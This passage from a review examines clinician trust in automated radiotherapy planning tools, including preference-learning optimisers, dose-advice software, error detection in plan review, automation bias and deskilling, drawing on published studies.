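The participants judged a solver by trying to beat it. With the button, they typically improved about three of the medium solver's six answers and five of the poor solver's, but only one person ever improved on the good solver. They didn't need to find the best route to see that a solver had missed something. They shortened the poor solver's routes by only 10.5% on average, although a route 30% longer than the best one could be shortened by about 23%.

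The evidence is still weak, because both differences from the group that could only look were barely significant and each group had only ten people. The group that could drag customers but had no button trusted the good solver more than the medium one, but its ratings didn't differ significantly from either other group's. Non-experts also spent longer on the problems when they could change the routes, so some of the benefit may have come from examining the problems more closely.

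### From routes to treatment plans

Liu and colleagues point out that their participants lost nothing by trusting a bad route, so the results may not hold where mistakes are serious. They also expect their approach to be less useful when there are several objectives, which is a bigger problem for radiotherapy. A route is scored only on total distance, so if someone moves a customer and the distance falls, the new route is better. But if an oncologist lowers the bladder dose and target coverage falls too, she has a different compromise and can't conclude that the optimiser did badly.

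Part of the method should carry over, though. Suppose the invented patient's plan has 98% coverage and a bladder dose of 500 cGy. The oncologist can lock the coverage at 98% and try to lower the bladder dose. If it drops to 480 cGy and nothing else gets worse, the original plan was inefficient, whatever the oncologist's preferences are, and she should trust the optimiser less. If the dose won't drop, she has some reason to trust the optimiser more.

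How far interaction justifies more trust depends on how well the tool searches for better plans. The button in the routing experiment always found the best order for one electrician's visits. A slider can reach only blends of the plans in its library, and some of Howard and colleagues' libraries made an achievable aim look impossible. An oncologist with a library like that could push the slider, see no improvement and become more confident in a poor plan, so that her trust would be higher but less accurate.

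Clinicians may also ignore the feature that would help them most. In the Monash interviews, nobody locked some seeds and re-optimised the rest, although most said it would be useful. Instead, they added and removed seeds and steered needles by hand. This manual editing is closer to dragging customers without the button, which had no clear advantage over just looking.

### What the Active-MoSH study measured

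Active-MoSH, the system that learns when a clinician moves aims and limits, has had its own test of trust. The 21 online workers who chose magazine covers for Chen and colleagues rated each type of feedback from 1 to 5:

| Type of feedback | Trust | Mental effort | Able to express preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving aims and limits (Active-MoSH) | 4.50 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Choosing between two | 3.83 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
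| Ranking every option | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Ranking the top three | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.58 |

Active-MoSH received the highest trust ratings, by between half a point and a full point (p = 0.01 to 0.05), but it also took the most effort. That is a drawback in brachytherapy, where time is short. Workers could take part twice, and the researchers used only the trust ratings from second sessions to allow for the method's novelty. This weakens the trust result because it leaves out anyone who tried the method once and didn't return.

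Nobody used a deliberately worse version of Active-MoSH, so the ratings show that people trusted it, but not whether they would have trusted it less if it had left out the best pictures.

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure confidence from behaviour. They reasoned that a confident person stops soon after a good option appears, while a doubtful one keeps looking in case there is something better. If a person stops after *M* rounds and a good option first appeared in round *G*, the score is

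1 − (*M* − *G*)/*M*, which simplifies to *G*/*M*.

"Good" means close to the best available choice for the task, as the researchers defined it. Four invented users show how the score behaves:

| User | First good option | Stops after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Round 4 | Round 5 | 0.80 |
| Ben | Round 4 | Round 8 | 0.50 |
| Cara | Round 1 | Round 2 | 0.50 |
| Dev | None so far | Round 2 | Undefined |

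Ana and Ben fit the theory. Cara, like Ana, stopped one round after the first good option, but she scored much lower because the system found her a good option sooner. The measure therefore gives lower scores when the system is faster. It also doesn't account for which option the person picks, so someone who chooses a bad picture in the round when a good one first appears gets a perfect score. Finally, people may stop because they are tired, which is a particular concern with the method they found most demanding.

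Dev is the user who matters most for safety. He trusts the system so much that he stops before it has shown him anything good, which is what over-trust would look like here. The formula gives him no score, so the average score could be high even if many users were like him.

The results are mixed even if the measure is sound. In the main comparison, Active-MoSH had no significant advantage. After people had used it for four tasks in a row, their average score reached 0.82, significantly higher than for the other methods. However, the researchers didn't give people the same practice with those methods.

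In another test, the average was 0.80 with C-MoSH, the component that checks for overlooked options, and 0.62 without it (p = 0.04). Chen and colleagues conclude that C-MoSH is the main source of users' confidence. They may be right, but C-MoSH could reassure people just as much when its search has missed a better option. The researchers could test this by hiding the best options from some participants and checking whether those participants keep looking.

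### Dose advice for lung and liver cancer

Physicians know far more about their patients than online workers know about magazine covers, so they might be better at judging when to follow advice. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied this with ARCliDS in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*. Partway through radiotherapy, this program uses the patient's response so far to recommend a dose for each remaining session.

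Nine physicians, some still in training, each considered eight past patients with lung cancer. Eight physicians did the same for nine patients with liver cancer, making 72 decisions for each disease. For every patient, the physician first chose a dose alone, then saw the program's recommendation and its predictions of tumour control and complications across a range of doses, and chose again.

The physicians changed 41 of the lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the liver decisions (47%), mostly towards the recommended dose. Some physicians might have changed their decisions on a second look even without advice, and the study had no comparison group to test this.

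Nobody knows whether the new decisions were better, because the patients had already been treated and there was no way to find out how they would have done on another dose. Niraula and colleagues instead scored each dose with ARCliDS's own predictions:

score = chance of tumour control × (1 − chance of complications).

A perfect score is 1. Scores for changed lung decisions rose by 0.0011 on average, but the median change was a fall of 0.0011. Scores for changed liver decisions rose by 0.0059 on average, with a median rise of 0.0034. Niraula and colleagues interpret this as an overall improvement for both diseases, but even the liver gain is only about half a percentage point. The score also wouldn't reflect any mistake in the program's predictions, including one that had persuaded the physician to change the dose.

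Most of the changes traded tumour control against the risk of complications. In lung cancer, 31 of the 41 changes raised the predicted chances of both tumour control and complications. In liver cancer, 25 of the 34 lowered both.

One physician's decisions show how hard it is to judge trust from behaviour alone. This physician changed none of the lung doses and commented that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose. But for one liver patient, the same physician cut the dose from 7 to 4 Gy per session, close to the recommended 4.2 Gy, after noticing that the predicted chance of tumour control hardly depended on the dose.

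The change may have relied too heavily on that prediction, which may have been the program's weakest. Treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the program's data, so there were very few failures from which it could learn which doses are too low. The refusal, by contrast, relied on evidence from outside the program.

The physicians also rated their trust in each recommendation from 0 to 5. Higher ratings tended to accompany final doses closer to the recommended ones (correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver). This shows that physicians tended to follow the advice they trusted, but not whether the advice deserved that trust. One lung physician rated every recommendation 5 and changed none of them.

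Advice also made the physicians agree with one another slightly more. Agreement for individual physicians rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This could be a benefit if the advice is good, but bad advice spreads the same mistake to more patients.

The physicians couldn't steer ARCliDS or ask it for a different recommendation. They could look up its predictions for other doses, and some used these to choose their own dose. Because all of them had the same display, the study can't show whether exploring the predictions improved their judgement.

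### When the plan is for a real patient

Oncologists chose McIntosh and colleagues' automatic prostate plans less often when the choice determined a patient's real treatment, according to an account from the Toronto hospital network where the study took place (UHN, 2021). The software took a new patient's outlined scan, found the most similar cases among 99 past patients and worked out a plan from theirs. In blinded comparisons with a human planner's plan, oncologists chose the software's plan in 83% of cases when the patient had already been treated, but in only 61% when the patient was about to receive the chosen plan.

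The oncologists didn't know which plan came from the software. Unless they recognised its style, the drop can't reflect a loss of trust in AI, although people often describe it that way. They may have examined the plans more carefully, or preferred a more familiar dose pattern, when a patient's treatment depended on the choice. The two groups also contained different patients, although UHN describes them as similar. Nobody knows whether 83% or 61% better reflects the plans' quality.

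The hospital went on to use the software for most of its prostate patients. According to UHN, building it took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. During that time, the team consulted oncologists continuously and showed them how well the plans were performing. Showing clinicians regular results is a sensible way to calibrate their trust, but widespread use doesn't prove that the trust was accurate. Two of the study's authors receive royalties from RaySearch for related technology.

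A more recent study in Heidelberg was less favourable to automation. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow that used RaySearch's software to automate both outlining and planning. For 22 patients awaiting treatment, oncologists compared the automated result with the hospital's usual one without knowing which was which. They considered 19 of the automated plans acceptable (86%), but chose the usual plan in 11 cases and the automated plan in four. They called the two equivalent in six cases and rejected both in one. The 11 to 4 split could be chance (p = 0.12 on a simple sign test).

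The oncologists based their choices on visible differences between the plans, which looks more like careful judgement than a general suspicion of automation. The automated target outlines were about a fifth smaller at the median, and some stopped too short at the lower end of the prostate. The automated plans also spared the rectum slightly less well. The smaller outlines weren't necessarily wrong, and the staff who drew the usual ones had MRI scans for ten of the patients, while the software had only the planning CT.

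They also rated target coverage good in all 22 automated plans, compared with 19 of the usual plans. An oncologist who relied on coverage alone would have trusted the automated plans more, although the software was covering a smaller target.

The oncologists in both Toronto and Heidelberg chose between finished plans, so neither study can show whether steering would have improved their judgement. Sliders might have helped the Heidelberg oncologists find out whether the rectum could have received less dose, but wouldn't have fixed the main complaint, which was the small target outlines.

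## Can clinicians catch a bad plan before they approve it?

The power to refuse a plan helps only if the clinician notices that something is wrong with it. In studies where researchers planted errors in plans, medical physicists using their usual review methods found about two-thirds of the errors. Nearly all of this research concerns definite mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a wrong scan. Much less research has tested whether oncologists notice a poor trade-off, partly because it is harder to say what counts as a miss.

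### What physicists find and miss

*The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined near misses, errors that staff caught before they harmed a patient. One hospital had logged 522 potentially severe or critical near misses in three years, and 356 of them arose before the physics review. The researchers judged that the review could have caught 180 of the 356. Of those 180, 125 reached the review, and the physicists caught 47 of those 125 (38%).

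The true rate could be higher or lower. The log leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which makes the review look better than it is. But physicists may not log every mistake they fix on the spot, which makes it look worse.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly how many there are. For Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, eight physicists reviewed six mock patient charts containing 17 errors. They found the error in 67% of 113 opportunities, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 75%. The rate depended heavily on the type of error. (The isocentre is the point in the patient around which the machine rotates.)

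| Planted error | Reviews that found it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the images used to position the patient | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Plan built on the wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

Reviewers can easily compare the planned dose with the prescription because both are written down. But a plan built on the wrong scan can be consistent in every other respect, so they also have to ask whether the scan is the right one.

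Software can take over some of the simple comparisons. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016, without testing a program, that software could detect 29% of the hospital's events and 64% of those in an international database. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (2020) draws on six years of using such a program and concludes that a department also needs a standard plan document and a checklist.

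### A checklist for machine-made plans

The Radiation Planning Assistant, which MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas is developing for clinics in poorer countries, draws the outlines and makes the plan automatically. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) had eight physicists each review ten of the assistant's plans, five of which contained deliberate errors. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%). At least two weeks later, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%, p = 0.02).

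Without the checklist, they were worst at noticing that the whole dose was scaled too high or too low. Only a quarter found that error, compared with three-quarters with the checklist. Some of the overall improvement may have come from practice, though, since everyone used the checklist second.

Most of the physicists thought 90 items were too many, so the researchers cut the list to 18 and tested it on trainee physicists. The eight trainees without the short list found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six who used it found 21 of 30 (70%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so the evidence for the short list, which the developers intend clinics to use, is weaker than the evidence for the long one. Only one of the 14 trainees noticed a target outline that didn't match the prescription.

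The physicists' 68% is almost the same as the 67% for Gopan and colleagues' mock charts. But the errors and reviewers were different, so the similarity doesn't show that machine-made plans are as easy to check as human ones. A better test would give all reviewers the same faulty plans and tell only some reviewers that a machine had made the plans.

### Errors that leave the numbers looking good

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested five physicists on 20 prostate plans from a prototype of the same software. A person still has to type in the prescription and the margin around the tumour, and the researchers entered wrong values for five of the plans. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one.

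They did much worse on margins. The hospital's standard was 6 mm around the prostate, reduced to 4 mm at the back, but four plans used 3 mm in every direction. These plans still met their coverage goals because the software measured coverage on a target that was too small. On the correct target, the median near-minimum dose to the prostate fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

Two physicists didn't comment on margins at all. The other three found every wrong margin, but they also flagged many correct ones:

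| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct plans flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 40% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 27% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 22% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 each | 0 of 16 each | – |

Wrong margins should be much rarer in practice than in this test. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, even physicist A would raise about 37 false alarms for each real error, and colleagues would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

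The physicists said that margins are hard to measure by hand because they are three-dimensional. Recreating the margin in another program doesn't confirm its size either, since different programs draw slightly different outlines from the same instructions. The researchers tried adding "NonStandardMargin" to the target's name, and later tried adding a reference outline with a 5 mm margin, but neither helped.

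The developers now propose preventing the error instead, by having the software fill in each hospital's usual margins and warn anyone who changes them. They are adding both features but haven't yet shown that these reduce mistakes.

An independent dose calculation can expose a calculation fault or a corrupted file, but it wouldn't catch a wrong margin. In this standard safeguard, a second program recalculates the dose from the machine settings and compares it with the plan. Even if the target is drawn wrongly, the dose to it can be calculated accurately. The check also doesn't assess whether the bladder dose is too high for the patient.

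Programs that judge plan quality can also miss problems. *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that expresses each dose metric as a percentage of its limit, combines the percentages with a geometric mean, and ranks the result against past plans. Lower scores are better, but a plan that breaks a limit can score better than one that doesn't. A plan with two organs at 150% and 50% of their limits scores about 87, while a plan with both at 90% scores 90. Low values can therefore hide a large violation, which Cui, Wang and colleagues argue the geometric mean prevents. The system also lists every broken limit, and a clinician should read that list before looking at the score. The developers have not yet carried out a clinician-led validation.

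### Missing pieces of a target

Failure mode and effects analysis ranks possible errors before they happen. Experts score each error from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports these scores for the Radiation Planning Assistant. A wrong prescription scores 9 × 6 × 3 = 162. A faulty automatic outline of the target scores 5 × 9 × 6 = 270, the highest of the seven selected hazards. It is less severe than a wrong prescription, but the experts expected it to be more common and harder to spot.

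The researchers then tested whether people could spot such errors by deleting ten slices from an automatic target outline and asking physicists to approve it. A software bug interrupted the first session, so they restarted the test with three other physicists. All three missed the gap, but they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The physicists weren't used to being responsible for outlines, and they found the software's report overwhelmingly long.

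Redesigning the display may help with other errors. Four trainee oncologists caught 75% of the errors in a prescription form, and most of those they missed were wrong choices of lymph nodes. After the developers reorganised the form, five new trainees caught every error, although groups this small could differ by chance.

Clinicians can notice a fault and still approve the work. In one study, five radiation therapists, the staff who take the scans and deliver the treatment, checked CT scans with three planted faults. One therapist pointed out all three faults aloud, got distracted, and then approved every scan. Software could reduce this risk by requiring the reviewer to resolve each concern before the approval button works.

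Several imperfect checks can be effective together. Nealon and colleagues cite a study by Ford and colleagues in which physics review caught 63% of errors alone and 97% when combined with physician checks, therapist checks and beam measurements. But combining checks helps only if they miss different errors. If everyone assumes that someone else has checked the outline, a gap in it can get past every check.

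### Peer review

Many departments hold weekly chart rounds, where oncologists review one another's plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped faulty plans into these meetings, and the reviewers caught 55% of the clinically significant problems.

*Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020) points out that the meetings allowed only about 75 seconds per case. Reviewers caught 75% of the faulty plans presented in the first half hour and 25% of those presented in the last. The detection rate also rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as more of the oncologists found out about the study. They evidently found more errors when they expected some.

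Talcott and colleagues therefore suggest shortening meetings and routinely adding faulty plans. The rise during their study is encouraging, but the study wasn't a controlled test of either idea. Most of the faulty plans were for palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms, and reviewers may look at those plans less closely.

Chera and colleagues propose holding peer review before planning, when a correction doesn't mean throwing away a finished plan. They hold such meetings daily. In nearly 12,000 cases at one of their institutions, about a third of the changes from these meetings were to outlines, and another third fixed a mismatch between the outlines and the prescription. Physicists reviewing finished plans have trouble seeing these sorts of error. However, the figures count only what the meetings changed, so they don't show how much the meetings missed.

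*Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* compares one department's checks with a list of high-risk errors from the AAPM. Five errors on the list lacked adequate checks, including three of the ten ranked most dangerous. The department's daily review of outlines was especially effective for finding mistakes before planning began.

### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians can miss an error because it is hard to see. Automation bias can also make them miss errors they would have caught on their own.

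*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
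|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

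The group given some wrong recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the first group's recommendations were wrong, so scores on those cases probably fell by closer to 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect among those who read the bad advice may be larger still.

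Every group in the trial had AI and took the course, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none or whether the training helped. On the first question, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were unaided.

These experiments apply only partly to treatment planning. The physicians could read a case and reach their own diagnosis, but an oncologist can't work out the best dose unaided to check the software's plan against it. That probably makes over-reliance more likely in planning, since people tend to defer more when the output is harder to verify. But several people usually check a plan before treatment, whereas each physician in the experiments decided alone. The advice was also wrong far more often than anyone would accept from planning software.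 Rarer errors could do less harm in total, but they also give clinicians less reason to stay alert.

### Reviewing a plan while the patient waits

Online adaptive radiotherapy gives clinicians only minutes to check a plan. The team scans the patient on the treatment table at the start of a session, and software makes a new plan for that day's anatomy. Margins can then be smaller, because the plan no longer has to cover every way the bladder might have moved since the original scan.

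Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, describe the checks in one such system. AI outlines nearby organs, and the radiation oncologist corrects them. The software uses those outlines to fit the original target to the new scan, and the oncologist corrects that too. The optimiser then makes a plan, which both a physician and a medical physicist must approve.

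The researchers tested the target correction with 13 physicians, using scans from patients with bladder cancer. They chose small parts of the target where two outlining algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the true position. Each physician corrected outlines from both algorithms without knowing which algorithm had drawn them, and had about ten minutes per scan.

If the physicians had corrected the outlines fully, the starting point wouldn't have mattered. In fact, the outline that started out worse was still worse after correction in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). On average,

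error after correction ≈ 0.7 × error before correction,

so an outline that began 10 mm out of place ended up about 7 mm out. The factor ranged from 0.43 for the best physician to 1.03 for one who removed none of the error. Physicians with more than two years' experience of outlining did slightly better.

A second opinion might not help much. A consensus outline combining all 13 physicians' corrections still had about 62% of the original error, which wasn't significantly better than the average for individuals. The physicians had all started from the same wrong outline and tended to leave it wrong in the same direction.

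Nobody in the experiment drew the target from scratch, so the results could reflect deference to the software, blurry images or lack of time. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared manual outlines with edited AI outlines, using two oncologists and 15 patients. When the oncologists edited AI outlines instead of drawing their own, their agreement with each other on the target rose from 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical. But their edited outlines of the target and rectum were generally no closer to an expert panel's version than their manual ones, so the higher agreement was not a reliable sign of greater accuracy.

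Guberina and colleagues examined a wider margin as a remedy. After the physicians' corrections, 3 of the 13 test areas (23%) would still have received too little dose with a 3 mm margin, compared with 1 of 13 (8%) with a 7 mm margin. The areas were chosen because the algorithms had trouble there, so these percentages overstate the risk for a typical target. A wider margin also exposes more of the healthy tissue that adaptive treatment is supposed to spare.

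The study stopped at the outlines, so it doesn't show how often clinicians accept the finished plan. A high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, since teams might accept nearly every plan because the plans are good or because they have no time to find faults while the patient is on the table. Planting faulty plans in a simulated session would distinguish these explanations. Independent dose calculation matters more in this setting because the team can't test the beams with the patient there, but it still can't detect wrong outlines.

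### Keeping the skill to judge a plan

Automation may also make clinicians worse at noticing errors over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths in the bowel. In a 2025 Polish study, which *Augmentation or erosion* also covers, endoscopists found precancerous growths in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before their hospitals introduced AI. After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of the 648 procedures done without it (22.4%).

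The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed between the periods. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026) still describes the evidence as scarce.

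People who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI went on to do better than those trained conventionally, but their retrospective study covered only six endoscopists.

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for treatment planning, and colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to it. Spotting a growth is a visual skill that endoscopists use continuously, whereas a planner who stops adjusting weights by hand may lose a skill the hospital no longer needs. It would be more worrying if planners could no longer tell what is achievable, for example that a bladder dose of 500 cGy is too high for a patient whose bladder lies well away from the target. The novices in Kierkels and colleagues' study produced good head and neck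 plans after five practice cases, but the study didn't test whether they could recognise a bad one.

Hospitals could have staff plan some patients' treatment by hand and draw some outlines before seeing the AI's version. They could also train staff with planted errors, the subject of *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review* by Johnson, Schubert and colleagues. Physicists may check several plans before they find a serious problem, so simulated errors give them practice they don't get from ordinary work. No trial has yet shown that either approach preserves skill under automation. A hospital that repeated the planted-error test every few months could at least see whether its reviewers were getting worse.

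## When does preference learning weaken the clinician's control?

A plan can pass every safety check and still reflect priorities the oncologist doesn't hold. If she sets the weights or caps herself, she can at least see the numbers behind the plan. A system that learns from her feedback infers some of those numbers, and if it gets them wrong, the plans change without warning.

Preference learning can weaken the clinician's control in at least five ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. Studies show that clinicians' preferences are inconsistent and that optimisers make bad plans when an objective is missing. One published table shows a plan slightly over a limit. The other two risks, misread feedback and a search that narrows too soon, follow from how Active-MoSH and ALMo work, but the tests of those systems didn't measure how often either risk affects a plan.

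### Preferences that change with the question

Active-MoSH and ALMo assume that the oncologist has one set of ideal weights throughout the session. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the research on reference points that Chen and colleagues cite to justify how Active-MoSH interprets slider moves. That research found that changing a person's target also changes how they rank the options, so moving an aim may alter the preference that the software is meant to measure.

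The way software presents the options matters too. Nine radiation oncologists and ten medical physicists rated pairs of plans for five patients with prostate cancer. The oncologists preferred plans that underdosed the target by 2.5% to 4% and spared the rectum more, while the physicists preferred an underdosage of 1% to 2.5%. When both groups could also see each patient's trade-off curve, they systematically chose plans with an underdosage of only 0.5% to 1%, below the range either group had rated best. A system would therefore have learned different weights from the pair ratings than from the choices made with the curves. The choices made with the curves may be better informed, since a curve shows where a little more target coverage starts to add a lot of rectal dose, but the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm this.

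Clinicians also disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021) asked five oncologists and four physicists at one Italian hospital to score 65 plans from 1 to 7 without knowing how each plan was made. For 15 of the plans, at least one person would have started treatment immediately while another called the plan unacceptable. One oncologist and one physicist scored all the plans again at least a month later.

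Ventura, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment*, asked three oncologists from different Portuguese hospitals to pick the better of two plans for each of 20 patients with cancer behind the nose. Each oncologist saw four of the pairs twice, with the plans' positions swapped the second time. One oncologist made the same choice in two of the four repeats and another in only one. For the third, the text reports three matching choices, but the published agreement statistic fits two. Overall, the choice changed in six or seven of the 12 repeats.

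The table shows both studies. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judgement | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck: exact score from 1 to 7 | 28% (median pair) | 52% and 40% |
| Head and neck: acceptable or not | 79% (median pair) | 97% and 86% |
| Behind the nose: better of two plans | Kappa 0.38 | Kappa 0.25, 0.25 and −0.13 |
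| Behind the nose: quality in three grades | Kappa 0.63 | Kappa 0.78, 0.89 and 0.78 |

Individual clinicians were much more consistent in judging whether a plan was good enough than in choosing the better of two good plans. But agreement between clinicians on acceptability is less impressive than it looks, because much of it could arise by chance. The median observer in Cagni and colleagues' study rejected about 19% of the plans, and two people who each rejected 19% at random would agree on about 69% of them.

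Some of the inconsistency may be harmless to patients. The oncologists in Ventura and colleagues' study rated more than two-thirds of the plans "good", so many of the choices were probably between plans of similar quality. A scoring tool tested on the same pairs ranked them differently from the oncologists only when the two plans had nearly equal scores. But a learning system still uses these near-arbitrary choices as evidence of what the clinician prefers. Over hundreds of choices, the random ones would cancel out. A brachytherapy session may include only five or ten, so a couple of arbitrary answers could push the search in a direction that nobody intended.

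Clinicians agree more when plans differ more clearly. In Wheeler and colleagues' study, the oncologist and dosimetrist who reviewed the automatic prostate plans agreed on all but one. In *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality*, two oncologists ranked three plans for each of 20 patients. They agreed on only 38 of the 60 positions, but both usually ranked the same kind of automatic plan first, one in 16 cases and the other in 14.

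Because of this disagreement, it also matters whose preferences the software learns. The prostate ratings suggest that a physicist using the sliders would push the search towards coverage before the oncologist had seen a plan. But in Cagni and colleagues' study, oncologists agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with physicists, so the feedback should come specifically from the oncologist treating the patient.

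Ventura and colleagues instead inferred one set of weights from the plan that at least two of the three oncologists preferred in each pair. That gives a department a common standard, but an oncologist who is regularly outvoted has no influence on it.

None of these comparisons included the patients' views. Ventura and colleagues list experience, emotions and the patient's socioeconomic status among the factors that can affect an oncologist's decision. Software that infers weights from the decision will include the effects of all these factors in what it presents as a medical preference. If a patient has said that she fears bladder damage more than a slightly higher chance of recurrence, the oncologist can enter that as a tighter bladder aim before the search begins. If the oncologist never asked her, the software can't infer her preference from how the oncologist moves the sliders.

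Repeating a few pairs, as Ventura and colleagues did, would also help to set how fast the software learns. Suppose an oncologist has an 85% chance of choosing plan A over plan B each time she sees that pair. If she sees it twice, her answers would match about 75% of the time. If they match only half the time, her choices on pairs like that are almost no evidence of her weights, and the software should hardly update on them. It could learn more by asking whether she would treat the patient with a given plan, since clinicians answer that question more consistently.

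### Loosening a limit just to look

An oncologist may loosen a limit because she is willing to accept a higher dose or because she wants to see what benefit it would bring, but Active-MoSH treats both as the same signal.

Whether the clinician tightens or loosens a limit, Chen and colleagues' rule gives the highest ranks to the plans that meet the new limit and are closest to it.

Suppose the invented patient's oncologist has a bladder aim of 440 cGy and a limit of 500 cGy, with a coverage aim of 95% and a limit of 90%. Her screen shows three plans:

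- 98% coverage and 480 cGy to the bladder
- 96% coverage and 440 cGy
- 92% coverage and 420 cGy

She loosens the bladder limit to 560 cGy to see how much coverage she would gain. All three plans are below 560 cGy, so the one with the highest bladder dose, 480 cGy, is closest to the limit and ranks first. She decides the gain isn't worth it and puts the limit back to 500 cGy. In this simplified example, the same three plans are still on the screen. All of them meet the restored limit, and the 480 cGy plan is still the closest, so it ranks first a second time.

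With the simplified scoring from the section on learning, the software's belief about her weights changes like this:

| Weight on coverage | At the start | After loosening to 560 cGy | After returning to 500 cGy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The limits are back where they started, but the software now rates a strong preference for coverage as almost three times as likely as a strong preference for sparing the bladder. Going back strengthened the first inference, even though the clinician had just looked at the higher dose and rejected it.

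This failure is inferred from the published rule. Chen and colleagues' simulations couldn't have revealed it, because their simulated user never moves limits just to explore, only to bring a hidden ideal plan inside them or to tighten them around it.

ALMo adapts the same interpretation and gives more weight to larger moves, so a large move the oncologist makes only to explore can outweigh a small, careful correction in the same round.

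Moving an aim can cause a related problem because Active-MoSH ranks the plans by their distance from the new aim in either direction. With an aim of 450 cGy, a plan that gives the bladder 460 cGy ranks above one that gives it 430 cGy, although the lower dose is better if everything else is equal. Active-MoSH's utility function contradicts this ranking by giving the 430 cGy plan a higher bladder score, and the update may reduce the bladder's weight to reconcile the two.

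Dias, Dias and colleagues (2021), in *Learning target-based preferences through additive models*, identified this flaw in an older method that measures distance from an ideal point, and proposed a one-sided penalty instead. For a dose *y*, a reference value *x* and a weight *w*,

penalty = *w*(*y* − *x*)² if *y* is above *x*, and 0 otherwise.

With a reference value of 450 cGy and a weight of 1, the older method assigns a penalty of 400 to a dose of 430 cGy and a penalty of 100 to a dose of 460 cGy. The one-sided version assigns penalties of 0 and 100, so the lower dose correctly gets the lower penalty. Dias and colleagues fitted their model to one experienced oncologist's choices from 40 pairs of plans, allowing for some inconsistent answers. The model picked the same plan as the oncologist most of the time, which is encouraging, but a test with one oncologist can't show how well the method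 would fit others.

Active-MoSH also treats a round without changes as a sign of approval, but the clinician may have made no changes because she was undecided or busy with something else.

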